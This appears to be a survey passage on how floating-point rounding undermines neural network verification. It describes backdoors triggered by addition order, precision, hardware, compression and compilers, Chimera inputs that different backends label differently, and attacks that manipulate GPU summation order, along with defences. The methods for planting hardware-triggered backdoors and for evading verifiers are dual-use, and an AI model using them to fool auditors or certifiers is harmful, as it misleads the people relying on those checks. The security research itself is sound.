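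The failure that Voráček and Hein found in randomised smoothing is not a small one. Consider an image with a single pixel of brightness a = 210/255, and a network that answers 1 if

(x − a) + a = x

and 0 otherwise. In exact arithmetic the answer is always 1. In floating-point arithmetic, subtracting a and adding it back can change the last digits. Noisy copies of the original pixel practically always pass the test, because adding noise to a can produce only certain numbers. Noisy copies of a black pixel pass only 46% of the time, so the vote there is 0. With σ = 0.5, the method certifies a radius of 1.26 around the original pixel, although black is only 0.82 away.

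The proof of the smoothing theorem relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby images, which prevents any network from reliably telling which image a copy came from. Voráček and Hein show that in floating-point arithmetic the copies of two CIFAR-10 images may barely overlap, even if the images look identical. They built a classifier that divides CIFAR-10 into two classes and receives a certificate of radius 3 for each of 1,000 test images, although every one of those images has an adversarial example within a distance of 1.

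### Theoretical and practical soundness

Many designers of verifiers knew about rounding and took care that their own calculations allowed for it. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this solves the wrong problem. They distinguish two properties:

- A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic.
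- A verifier is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the network can produce where it actually runs, with that system's precision, hardware, software and order of addition.

Their proof that theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness needs only three numbers. Let ω be 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. From there upwards, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 2 apart, so ω + 1 rounds back to ω. Now add 1, 1 and ω:

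- (1 + 1) + ω = ω + 2, with no rounding at all.
- (ω + 1) + 1 = ω, because each 1 disappears.

A verifier that adds the numbers in the first order using interval arithmetic gets the interval [ω + 2, ω + 2]. This interval contains the exact total, so the verifier is theoretically sound. But a computer that adds them in the second order outputs ω, which lies outside the interval. Networks have the same problem because every layer computes sums.

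Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives a valid lower bound if the verifier adds the terms in the order that produces the smallest floating-point result, and a valid upper bound if it uses the order that produces the largest. But no simple rule finds these orders. For the numbers ω, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives ω + 6, while adding from smallest to largest gives ω + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the extreme order is NP-hard in general.

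To test real verifiers, they took an MNIST network with 98.11% accuracy and added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition. A single added neuron sums a fixed list of numbers, regardless of the image, and the result depends on how the computer calculates. If the result is the one the attacker chose, the backdoor shifts all the logits by one class, and accuracy drops to 0.11%.

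| Network | Numbers that the neuron adds | Result from left to right | Result that opens the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | ω, 1, −ω | 0 in 32-bit, 1 in 64-bit | either, as the attacker chooses |
| Order1 | ω in four equal parts, 1, −ω in four equal parts, all repeated 15 times | 0 | anything above 0 |
| Order2 | 1/256 repeated 512 times, ω, −ω | 2 | 0 |
| Order3 | 1 repeated 512 times, ω, −ω | 512 | 0 |

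Szász and colleagues ran the three order-based networks in eight settings, covering every combination of two software frameworks, a CPU or a GPU, and batches of 1 or 10 images. The Order1 backdoor activated in five settings. With PyTorch on the GPU, the network's accuracy was 0.11% for single images and 98.11% for batches of ten. The Order2 backdoor activated in one setting. The Order3 backdoor never activated, because that would require ω to come first or second among more than 500 numbers.

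They then ran eight verifiers on the first 100 test images, with an L∞ budget of 0.1. A practically sound verifier should certify none of them, since in some possible setting the network gets almost every image wrong. The results were:

- All eight failed on Precision and Order3.
- All eight passed on Order1, although MIPVerify and a verifier called MN-BaB did so only because the backdoor opened on the computer running the verifier.
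- On Order2, DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono passed, while MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN failed.

When MIPVerify failed, it certified 97 of the 100 images, as many as for the original network without a backdoor. Szász and colleagues attribute the four successes on Order2 to luck, such as wider intervals that happened to include the dangerous result. The Order3 failure is the least convincing in practice, since no tested setting activated its backdoor, but they argue that a verifier should cover every order because nobody can list all those a complex system might use.

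### Ordinary networks and altered ones

No ordinary training run would produce a neuron that adds and subtracts 16,777,216. Szász and colleagues call their backdoors "quite obvious to detect" and describe their motivation as theoretical. So it is fair to ask whether rounding ever invalidates a certificate for a network nobody has tampered with.

Murray tested this with a Lipschitz-based certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. For ordinary MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks running in FP32, a search close to the boundary found false certificates, but only for perturbation budgets between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the budgets people use in practice, such as 0.3 for MNIST, an attack on every certified test image found none. Most images passed the check by a margin far larger than the possible rounding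 error.

Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every output of the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the final layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost perfectly. In FP32, representable numbers near a million are 0.06 apart, so the final sums contain large rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the budget that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 and 370 false certificates, and the true numbers may be higher because the search could miss some.

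So the objection holds for honestly trained networks in FP32, but it fails when whoever supplies the weights has a reason to cheat. Jia and Rinard describe a company that uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted source. Voráček and Hein imagine a manufacturer that fakes certificates on a test set it knows a regulator will use. Lower precision also weakens the objection. When Murray ran the ordinary networks in FP16, false certificates appeared for budgets between 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than in FP32.

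### Allowing for rounding

The simplest way to allow for rounding error is to claim slightly less than the verifier proved, such as a perturbation budget of 0.09999 after verifying 0.1. Jia and Rinard reject this because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough. Jin and colleagues show that it is easy to construct a linear classifier with an adversarial example 0.1 inside the certified radius. With extreme inputs, they found rounding errors of up to about 1,000 in the radius.

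Interval arithmetic guarantees the verifier's own calculation. The computer rounds the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up at every step, and finally reports the lower end of the interval for the radius. This reduced the success rate of Jin and colleagues' attack on random linear classifiers from about 50% to zero. But the example with 1, 1 and ω already uses interval arithmetic, so the guarantee doesn't cover a network that adds in a different order from the verifier.

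Murray instead calculates how large the allowance has to be for each network and input. The certificate requires

margin − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the original image, and E₂ bounds it for every image within the budget. Both are needed because the Lipschitz constant applies only in exact arithmetic. E₁ relates the computed margin at the original image to the exact one, the Lipschitz constant relates that exact margin to the one at the changed image, and E₂ relates the exact margin there to the computed one.

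The error limits hold for any order of addition. In FP32, the error in a sum of n products is at most about n × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1, 1 and ω, this limit is about 3, so the range of possible results is ω − 1 to ω + 5, which includes the problematic result ω.

Such a worst-case allowance can remove many certificates. Murray recovers some of them by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how far the FP32 values actually deviate. The table gives the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified.

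| Network and L2 budget | Ignoring rounding | With the worst-case allowance | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-10 because its images are long vectors and its perturbation budget is small. The limits on rounding error grow with the length of the input, so they are large relative to the budget. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost less than one percentage point.

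Murray's certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. It covers fully connected ReLU networks and assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest number, as the IEEE standard prescribes. Tensor cores don't follow that rule for low-precision formats. In FP16, the certifier's allowance for rounding error becomes so large that it can't certify anything.

A verifier can also model the exact order of operations. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic is practically sound if the network always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. The certificate then holds only for that system. A new GPU, a different batch size or a switch to Winograd convolution could invalidate it, so Jia and Rinard recommend stating which implementations each verifier's results cover. Kernels that fix the order of addition, such as those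 Cooper and colleagues ran on three GPUs, would make this approach more realistic.

General program-checking tools would capture such details automatically if applied to the network's actual code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests these tools on 912 pieces of neural-network code, from single activation functions to whole networks. Murray reports that the largest network in this collection has 170,000 parameters and that the tools solve few of the problems.

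A network that calculates with whole numbers avoids the difficulty, because whole numbers give the same total in any order as long as they fit in the available bits. Jia and Rinard describe a way to get the same effect with floating-point hardware. If every exact result must be a multiple of some step, and the rounding error is always less than half a step, then rounding to the nearest multiple restores the exact result. The verifier and the deployed network then compute the same function. But the network must be much coarser, and Jia and Rinard note that researchers have studied robust training far less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

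## Can an attacker find inputs whose answer depends on the computer?

Ordinary images rarely fall between two computers' decision boundaries, but a search can find images that do, and these get a different answer on each computer. Researchers first searched for such images to identify hardware, and later to show that an attacker could exploit the disagreement.

### Images that identify a processor

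*Forensicability of Deep Neural Network Inference Pipelines* (2021) introduced such inputs as a forensic tool. Someone who rents a particular processor may want to check that the provider uses it. A network's exact output probabilities can reveal whether it does, since nine machines produced at least four different sets of them. These tiny differences disappear if a service returns only the label, so the paper constructs boundary samples, images so close to the boundary that different processors may label them differently. In batches of 100 such images, 48% received conflicting labels for MNIST, 12% for Fashion MNIST and 3% for CIFAR-10.

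Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021) developed a more thorough search in *iNNformant*. It follows the gradient towards the boundary, takes smaller steps as the top two probabilities approach each other, and turns back if it crosses. Once the image is close enough, the search compares the labels from all the candidate processors and keeps adjusting the image until one family gives a different label from all the others. With four families of Intel and AMD processors, this worked for 70.5% of 400 Fashion MNIST images and 28.25% of 400 CIFAR-10 images. Two older Intel processors labelled one of these images "coat" with probability 49.99996%, while the other processors labelled it "shirt" with probability just above 50%.

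These images had pixel values with many decimal places, and they no longer worked after rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. The search also found no boundary samples for ImageNet in a reasonable time, and it didn't cover GPUs.

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024), Zhang, Foerster and colleagues extended the approach to GPUs and to images with whole-number pixel values. With access to the model's weights, they could tell GPUs apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. The boundary search separated an H100 from an RTX 8000, but not an RTX 8000 from the closely related RTX 2080 Ti, because the two produced identical results. Without access to the weights, accuracy was at most three times that of random guessing.

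Zhang and colleagues found the boundary search unsuitable for language models, partly because text can't change gradually, so they looked for patterns in the logits instead. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes software that also needs no special inputs. It reproduces, bit for bit, what a language model would output on several NVIDIA GPUs, so an auditor can use the rounding errors as a signature of the hardware and software.

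### Chimera examples

In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller and colleagues ask whether an attacker could mislead a system with inputs whose label depends on the backend. They define a Chimera example as a valid input that gets a different label from every backend compared, even though all the backends run the same model. They found images that got three different labels from three backends.

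An input is "valid" if it could occur in normal use. In an ordinary image, each pixel value must be one of 256 levels, so the attacker can't fine-tune it with extra decimal places.

This makes Chimera examples harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The difference between two backends comes from rounding, which gives an attacker no useful gradient to follow. A tiny change to the input usually leaves a rounded number unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. The attacker is also limited to whole pixel values, and the points this allows near an image may all miss the gap.

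An attacker can partly get around the grid by changing several pixels together, which allows finer adjustments to the margin than changing one pixel. In the linear two-pixel example, the margin has a slope of 1.8 for the first pixel and 2.4 for the second. Raising the first pixel by one brightness step moves the margin by 1.8/255, or about 0.0071. Raising the second by one step and lowering the first by one moves it by only 0.6/255, or about 0.0024. A photograph has thousands of pixel values, so there are far more combinations, and some of them bring the margin extremely close to zero.

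### A tug-of-war between backends

Möller and colleagues give each backend a different target label, such as "cat" for one and "dog" for the other. Each backend computes the direction of change to the image that would make its own target more probable, and the search moves the image in the average of the two directions.

With two options and the usual loss, each backend pulls more strongly the less probable its target is. The pull towards "dog" is proportional to the probability of "cat", and vice versa, so

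net pull towards "dog" ∝ probability of "cat" − probability of "dog".

If the network gives "cat" a probability of 90%, the net pull is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 towards "dog". At 60% it is only 0.2, and at 50% the two pulls cancel. If the image crosses the boundary, the net pull reverses and brings the image back, so the search stays near the boundary. An attack with a single target would continue past it.

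The two backends compute almost the same gradients, so the search can use them to bring an image close to the gap but not to steer it precisely inside. The search checks both backends' labels at every step and stops when they differ.

Pixel values must be whole numbers, so the search keeps an unrounded copy of the image in which small steps can add up. It computes gradients and checks labels on a rounded version. When Möller and colleagues computed the gradients on the unrounded copy instead, they found less than half as many Chimera examples for pairs of CPU backends on CIFAR-10. For pairs that included a GPU, this made almost no difference.

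### How often the search succeeds

Möller and colleagues tested five CPU backends (OpenBLAS, BLIS, Eigen, Intel MKL and Apple Accelerate) and one GPU backend, Nvidia's cuBLAS. They compared the first four on the same processor, so any disagreement came from the software. All the networks used FP32 and processed one image at a time, because batch size can also affect rounding.

For each pair of backends, the searches started from 1,024 test images for Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 128 for ImageNet. Each search tried to find an input that one backend would assign to the correct class and the other to a randomly chosen wrong class. The table shows the share of searches that found such an input, called a Chimera example.

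| Dataset | Type of network | Two CPU backends | cuBLAS and a CPU backend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | fully connected | 16–22% | 17–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 9–18% | 95–96% |
| ImageNet | convolutional | 27–44% | 100% |

The GPU stands out only in the networks with convolutions. Möller and colleagues inspected PyTorch's code and found that all the CPU backends appear to use the same default routine for convolutions, so differences between them arise only in the fully connected layers at the end of the network. The GPU has its own convolution code, so differences can arise from the first layer onwards and accumulate.

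This explanation fits the Fashion MNIST results, where there are no convolutions and cuBLAS is no easier to separate from the CPU backends than they are from each other. It also fits Schlögl and colleagues' finding that the choice of convolution algorithm is a main cause of deviations on GPUs. One could test this directly by running the same convolution algorithm on the CPU and the GPU and checking whether the success rate falls.

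### Why ordinary attacks overshoot

A Chimera example must lie in the gap between the decision boundaries that different computers produce for the same network, whereas an ordinary adversarial example can lie anywhere on the wrong side of the boundary. *iNNformant* notes that attackers often push ordinary examples as far across as the perturbation budget allows, so that they also fool other networks.

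Even an attack that stops soon after crossing the boundary will usually go too far to make two machines disagree. In the linear two-pixel example, the boundary is 0.01 from the image, and the gap between the two machines' boundaries might be 0.000001 wide. DeepFool enlarges its final perturbation by 2%, which takes the image 0.0002 past the boundary, or 200 times the width of the gap. Both machines would then give the same wrong answer.

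Möller and colleagues compared their search with three alternatives:

| Search method | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10, two CPU backends | CIFAR-10, GPU and CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tug-of-war | 19.19% | 13.61% | 95.26% |
| Boundary samples | 0% | 1.41% | 67.38% |
| Binary search between two images | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | 18.14% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 0% | 0% | 1.76% |

Being near the boundary is not enough to make an input a Chimera example. The Carlini-Wagner attack should produce inputs close to the boundary, but only 1.76% of them were Chimera examples, even for GPU and CPU pairs, where the gap is widest.

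The method for finding boundary samples did much worse here than in its original tests on Fashion MNIST. One experiment compared processors, while the other mostly compared libraries. Möller and colleagues also required whole-number pixel values, which the original boundary samples couldn't satisfy.

### Pockets of disagreement

Möller and colleagues tested whether each Chimera example was an isolated point or part of a larger region where the backends disagree. They added random changes of a chosen size to each example and measured how often the backends still gave different labels. For this test, they allowed any floating-point pixel value.

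Almost every Chimera example lay in a pocket of disagreement. The pockets ranged in size from 1 to 100,000 ULPs. They rarely exceeded 100 ULPs between two CPU backends, and the largest occurred between the GPU and the CPU backends on CIFAR-10.

Converting these sizes to brightness helps explain the success rates. For pixel values between 0.5 and 1, one ULP is about 0.00000006. A pocket of 100 ULPs extends about 0.000006, or roughly 1/650 of a brightness step, so the nearest other valid image is usually far outside it. A pocket of 100,000 ULPs extends about 0.006, or one and a half brightness steps, so several valid images can fall into the same pocket, which makes the pocket much easier to hit.

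These distances are measured in random directions, which mostly run alongside the boundary. The pockets must be much narrower straight across it, for the same reason that aimed changes to an image have more effect than random ones.

### Defences

Adversarial training is a partial defence. It moves the boundary away from ordinary images, but the pockets move with it. When Möller and colleagues trained the Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples, the success rate fell by 30% to 40%. Their search begins with an ordinary attack that brings the image close to the boundary, and giving this stage more steps recovered some of the lost success. They couldn't train on Chimera examples because training takes place on a single backend.

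One defence hides the exact position of the input by adding a small amount of noise to each image before the network processes it. The noise depends on the image and a secret key, so the same image always gets the same noise and the answers remain repeatable. A slightly different image gets different noise, so an attacker without the key can't predict where the input will end up.

The noise has to be larger than the pockets. Möller and colleagues used noise of 1,000 ULPs for Fashion MNIST and 100,000 ULPs for CIFAR-10, and neither amount reduced the networks' accuracy. They then repeated the attack with an attacker who knew everything except the key and practised with a different key.

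| Test | Success without the defence | Success with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | 19.20% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, two CPU backends | 18.04% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10, GPU and CPU | 95.26% | 0% |

The 18.04% doesn't match the 13.61% that the paper gives elsewhere for the same undefended network, but the defence works well by either figure.

Keyed noise makes it hard for an attacker to place an image in a pocket where the backends disagree, but the pockets remain, and the noise can still move an image into one. An attacker who could submit many different images to both protected systems might therefore find a disagreement by chance, though the experiment didn't test this. Konrad Rieck, who leads the research group, says the attack surface "cannot be easily eliminated" and that the defence makes attacks harder, in *Even the smallest number can make a big difference*, an article from BIFOLD,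 the group's institute in Berlin.

Another option is to recompute any small-margin answer on one fixed system and use that result. Kasa and colleagues tested this on text classifiers where rounding had accidentally changed some labels. With a threshold chosen on separate data, the check recomputed 22% of new requests and caught all 44 disagreements. It should also catch Chimera examples if the threshold is high enough, since their margins are tiny. But it guarantees only that the answer is consistent. The input is still almost on the boundary, and the fixed system may give it the wrong label.

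### Changing the order of addition on one GPU

A Chimera example needs two backends that round differently. Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) show in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs* that a single GPU can also give different answers to the same input. This can happen because some operations use kernels in which the order of addition depends on which parallel threads finish first.

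They began with a linear classifier that had 1,000 inputs and placed points exactly on its boundary, where the score should be zero. When they deliberately varied the order of addition, the scores reached about 3 × 10⁻⁹ on either side of zero. In 1,000 identical runs on an H100, the scores reached only 0.9 × 10⁻⁹. Repeating a test many times can therefore miss flips that a different order of addition would cause.

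The sizes are puzzling because the experiment used 64-bit arithmetic, in which rounding errors should stay below about 10⁻¹² for inputs of around 1. Comparing the two ranges is more informative than looking at either range alone.

An attacker can influence the order in which a GPU adds numbers by running other work on it. Shanmugavelu and colleagues ran matrix multiplications in the background and searched automatically for the matrix size that most often produced the answer they wanted. For points close enough to the boundary, the classifier gave this answer in at least 82.7% of runs. The attack had no effect on points further away, where no order of addition could flip the answer.

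They then tested graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as scientific papers that cite each other. These models add up information from each item's neighbours, and the standard software adds it in no fixed order. The researchers trained 100 copies of one such model on Cora, a collection of papers, and counted how many of 500 papers each copy classified correctly. They called a flip reliable if the background work caused it in at least 75% of 1,000 runs.

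| Change to the input | Correct with fixed order | Correct under the background attack | Correct with the worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 402 | 389 | 383 |
| PGD, size 0.01 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Attack that minimises the margin, size 0.01 | 316 | 303 | 298 |

The last column comes from a search that uses gradients to optimise the order of addition. It runs faster than trying orders one by one, but it can miss worse orders, and a real GPU may never use the ones it finds.

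For unchanged inputs, the background attack reduced the number of correct answers by about two in 500. It did more damage when another attack had already moved the inputs towards the boundary. Shanmugavelu and colleagues give the largest drop as 4.6%, although the averages for that case, 316 and 303, differ by 4.1%. With PGD changes of 0.001 or 0.0001, the background work made no difference, and when the researchers required flips in at least 85% of runs, the attack stopped working.

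Running the additions in a fixed order removes this weakness. The researchers wrote a fixed-order version for their control runs, but warn that converting the standard software would take substantial work and might slow it down.

### What an attacker would need

Möller and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights and can run the model on both backends. This is realistic for a published model running on standard software. They argue that keeping the details secret is a poor defence, because companies don't usually treat their choice of backend as confidential. They didn't test an attacker without the weights, but Zhang and colleagues got weak results in that situation, which suggests the attack would be much harder.

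An attacker who has the weights and only wants a wrong answer can use an ordinary adversarial example, which is easier to find and usually works on every backend. A Chimera example is useful when the attacker benefits from backends disagreeing. For instance, an image might pass a check on a company's server and then receive a different label on a customer's phone. BIFOLD also suggests that conflicting answers could help attackers hide their traces, since investigators who rerun the input on another machine may not see the error.

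The attack also depends on the exact pixel values reaching the network. Resizing or recompressing an image can change many pixels by a whole brightness step or more, which would move it out of the small pockets between CPU backends. A software update or a different batch size could also shift the boundaries. The wider pockets between GPUs and CPUs leave more room for such changes, but Möller and colleagues didn't test whether Chimera examples still work after them. BIFOLD says that audio recordings and text could also be Chimera examples, although the experiments used only images.

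The attack on the order of addition doesn't need the weights, but the attacker must run work on the victim's GPU at the right moment and observe many answers to find a workload that has the desired effect. Cloud services that share a GPU between customers might allow this, and other customers' work could also cause flips by accident. Shanmugavelu and colleagues found that both background work and dividing a GPU into virtual parts changed the order of additions, while limiting its power had little effect.

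All these attackers must take the decision boundary as fixed, but someone who supplies the model can change its weights to move the boundary to a chosen input.

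## Can a model be altered so that a chosen input lies at the boundary?

An attacker can adjust a model's weights so that the boundary passes right next to a chosen input, and the adjustment can be so small that the model's accuracy hardly changes. Rounding differences between two computers then determine which answer the model gives for that input.

### The smallest weight change that flips an answer

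Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate how small the adjustment can be if only one layer changes. Suppose the layer receives an activation z, and the attacker wants its list of outputs to change by Δ. In the L2 norm, the smallest weight change that works has

size = ‖Δ‖ / ‖z‖.

To achieve it, each weight changes in proportion to the entry of z that it multiplies.

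Take the photograph with a logit of 4.13 for "cat" and 4.10 for "dog", and suppose that the last layer receives just two numbers, 3 and 4, so that z has length 5. The cheapest way to reach a tie is to lower the "cat" logit by 0.015 and raise the "dog" logit by 0.015. For "cat", the two weights fall by 0.0018 and 0.0024, which lowers the logit by 3 × 0.0018 + 4 × 0.0024 = 0.015. The weights for "dog" rise by the same amounts. The whole change has a size of about 0.0042, which agrees with the general formula for the last layer:

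smallest change = margin / (√2 · ‖z‖).

This is the distance formula applied to the last layer's weights instead of the pixels, because √2 · ‖z‖ is the length of the margin's gradient with respect to those weights. The formula is exact in this case because the logits are weighted sums. The gradient has the same length for every rival class, so the runner-up always requires the smallest weight change. When the input is changed instead, another class may require a smaller change than the runner-up.

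The same example shows why other images mostly keep their labels. An image with the activation (4, −3) is unaffected, because 4 × 0.0018 − 3 × 0.0024 = 0. For an image with the activation (4, 3), the lead of "cat" over "dog" shrinks by 0.029, which changes the label only if the lead was smaller than 0.029.

Altering an earlier layer requires working backwards from the desired logits to the output that layer should produce. The theorem therefore assumes that the later layers are invertible near that point. ReLU and pooling (which merges neighbouring values into one) often violate this assumption, and the formula may then give only an upper limit on the smallest change.

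Evans and Tanner tested the theorem on a five-layer network with invertible activation functions, which sorted points in a plane into four classes. The calculated minimum change was 0.42 for the first layer and about 0.10 for each of the last two. They then trained one layer at a time to flip the answer for a single point, with a penalty on large changes. All seven successful runs changed the layer by more than the calculated minimum, and all eight runs that stayed below it failed. In the fourth layer, where the minimum was 0.104, a change of 0.110 worked and one of 0.090 didn't. But the theorem fixes every logit in advance, so a smaller change to an earlier layer might flip the answer by producing different logits.

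### Hardware-triggered backdoors

In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller and colleagues turn this sensitivity to weights into an attack. They imagine a company that tests a model on one kind of GPU and runs it on another in production. The attacker supplies the model and wants one chosen image to get the wrong label only in production, so that rerunning it on a test machine reveals no error. The hardware triggers the error and the image is unchanged, whereas most backdoors respond to a visible pattern that the attacker adds to the input.

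Ordinary training can't produce this behaviour directly, because rounding differences provide no useful gradient. The method therefore alternates between two steps.

The first step, run on a single GPU, adjusts the weights to make the image's two highest logits nearly equal. Penalties keep the original class's logit highest and the weights close to their original values.

The second step looks for a version of the model in which rounding differences make the two GPUs choose different classes. Suppose one GPU computes a margin of 0.000003 for "cat" over "dog" and the other computes 0.000001, so both answer "cat". The method then tries many slightly different versions of the model. Some only change the order of additions inside a layer, and others change a few bits in the weights. In one version the two margins might be 0.000001 and −0.000001, so the GPUs disagree. If each version independently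 had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a disagreement, trying 100 of them would succeed 87% of the time.

### How often it works

Möller and colleagues used five Nvidia GPU configurations: an H100, an A100, an A40, a Quadro RTX 6000, and an A100 split by software into virtual GPUs. The ImageNet classifiers they attacked were two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, and a Vision Transformer (ViT). For every pair of GPUs, they ran the attack 100 times, each time on a fresh copy of the model with a randomly chosen training image as the target.

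The reported success rates are above 94% for all GPU pairs that compute different numbers. The ordinary and the partitioned A100 gave bit-identical results on ResNet-18, so the attack had no numerical difference to exploit. The 94% figure is slightly too high for ViT in FP32, where three of the GPUs averaged 94% across their partners with a spread of 6 points, so some individual pairs must have been lower. The two convolutional networks reached 100% on every GPU, excluding the identical pair.

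The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance, partly because the method discards any version that keeps less than 95%.

Using FP32 instead of FP16 or BF16 lowered the attack's success rate on ViT by only a few points. Higher precision makes accidental flips rarer, but it helps much less against an attacker who can shrink the margin to match.

On ViT, Möller and colleagues also measured what each part of the method contributes:

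| Version of the attack | Success on ViT |
|---|---|
| Near-tie only | 56% |
| Near-tie and reordered additions | 90% |
| Near-tie and changed bits | 94% |
| All three | 96% |

Moving the boundary was enough by itself to make the two GPUs produce different decisions in more than half of the cases. In the rest, the image was presumably close to the boundary but not between the two GPUs' versions of it.

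The altered weights don't have to be in the layers where the GPUs round differently. When the attack could change only ViT's first layer, it still succeeded 95% of the time, although some pairs of GPUs compute that layer identically. The change moves the margin close to zero, and rounding in later layers does the rest. (The same paper traces the flips layer by layer, using activation patching.)

An attacker can also make one chosen GPU produce the wrong label while all the others produce the right one. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts on the two convolutional networks. On ViT, it worked in 64% to 69% of attempts for three of the GPUs and in at least 90% for the two A100 configurations.

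### Why several images are harder than one

The success rate fell on all three models when the attack targeted more than one image. It could still exceed 50% with up to four images, but the attack became ineffective with more. Möller and colleagues explain that the method has to place every image near its own boundary while preserving the model's accuracy, and these aims can conflict.

The single-layer theorem shows how expensive a conflict can be. In the two-number example, suppose a second image has the activation (3, 4.1), almost the same as the first image's (3, 4). The attacker wants to lower the first image's margin by 0.03 without changing the second's. The weights for "cat" minus those for "dog" must then change by −0.41 and 0.3:

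- First image: 3 × (−0.41) + 4 × 0.3 = −0.03.
- Second image: 3 × (−0.41) + 4.1 × 0.3 = 0.

This requires a weight change about 85 times as large as the one for the first image alone, which would disturb the model's outputs on many other images. Randomly chosen photographs are rarely so similar, but each added target is another condition that the same weights have to meet.

Rounding also makes it harder to place several images at the boundary at once, because each image has to land inside its own narrow gap in the same version of the model. If one version in 50 works for any given image and the images behave independently, only one in 2,500 works for two.

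### How easily the near-tie breaks

Möller and colleagues tested whether the backdoors survive four changes that a user might make.

**Noise in the input.** The backdoors still worked after random changes of up to about 1,000 ULPs per pixel value, but quickly failed when the changes were larger. For pixel values above 0.5, 1,000 ULPs is about 1/66 of a brightness step, which is far too small to see. The backdoors probably tolerate this much noise despite the close tie because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel in the margin. In the earlier work on Chimera examples, noise a hundred times larger didn't reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy, so adding noise may disable the backdoors without reducing accuracy, although this would need to be tested separately on ImageNet models.

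Changing the batch size produced four groups of results, depending on the model and the GPUs: success stayed near 100%, dropped to about 50%, dropped to about 20%, or almost vanished. A new batch size helps only if it changes the rounding for the chosen image, and a user can't count on that.

**Mixed precision**, which runs parts of an FP32 model in a 16-bit format, left between 10% and 25% of the backdoors working. It changes the rounding that the attacker prepared for, but it also makes rounding errors larger, which widens the range in which two GPUs can disagree.

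**Fine-tuning.** Here the user continues training on a small amount of clean data. A single step removed almost all the backdoors:

| Change | ViT | ResNet-18 | EfficientNetV2-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed precision | about 25% | about 10% | about 20% |
| One step of fine-tuning | 5.98% | 0.34% | 0.00% |
| Two steps | 2.24% | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| Three steps | 0.62% | 0.22% | 0.00% |

The formula for the last layer shows why so little training is enough. If two GPUs compute margins that differ by 0.000002, and z has length 5, a weight change of 0.0000003 in the right direction takes the image out of the gap. An ordinary training step is likely to move the weights further than that. An engineered near-tie therefore lasts only as long as the model is not modified. It can survive a new batch size because that changes neither the weights nor the image.

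Möller and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for this reason. But they counted a backdoor as removed when the two GPUs agreed on the image's label, even though both could be wrong and the image could still be close to the boundary. The attacker in their tests also hadn't prepared for fine-tuning, and one who had might do better.

### Compression as the trigger

Many users compress a model before they deploy it, for instance by pruning it, which sets its smallest weights to zero. Compression changes the weights far more than rounding changes the arithmetic, so an attacker doesn't need a near-tie. Evans and Tanner trained image classifiers to ignore a white square in the corner of a picture until a user simplifies the last layer's weight matrix. In one CIFAR-10 network, the square produced the attacker's label for 10.1% of images before this compression, about the same as guessing, and for 96.2%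 afterwards. The attack was harder to hide in Phi-2, a language model, because the trigger already worked 45.5% of the time before compression.

Their theory gives a safe limit for such changes, even when they affect every layer. If L is the most that the logits can move per unit of weight change, no change smaller than margin / (√2 · L) can flip the answer. For one image with a margin of 2.55, they estimated L at about 564, which puts the limit at 0.0032. Pruning 10% of the weights produced a total change of 0.0020 and did not flip the answer. The answer first flipped at 17%, when the change was 29 times the limit. Pruning isn't aimed at the boundary, so the change can go well past the limit before the answer flips. Because L is an estimate, the limit doesn't guarantee that smaller changes are safe.

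### Compilers as the trigger

A compiler for neural networks translates a trained model into faster code for a particular chip. To save time, it merges and reorders operations. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give an example in which it replaces

((0.1 × x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

with 0.1 × x + 0.2. The two are equal in exact arithmetic but can round differently. In their tests with three unmodified compilers, compilation changed the outputs by less than a millionth and didn't change the label of any of the 100 images they tried per model.

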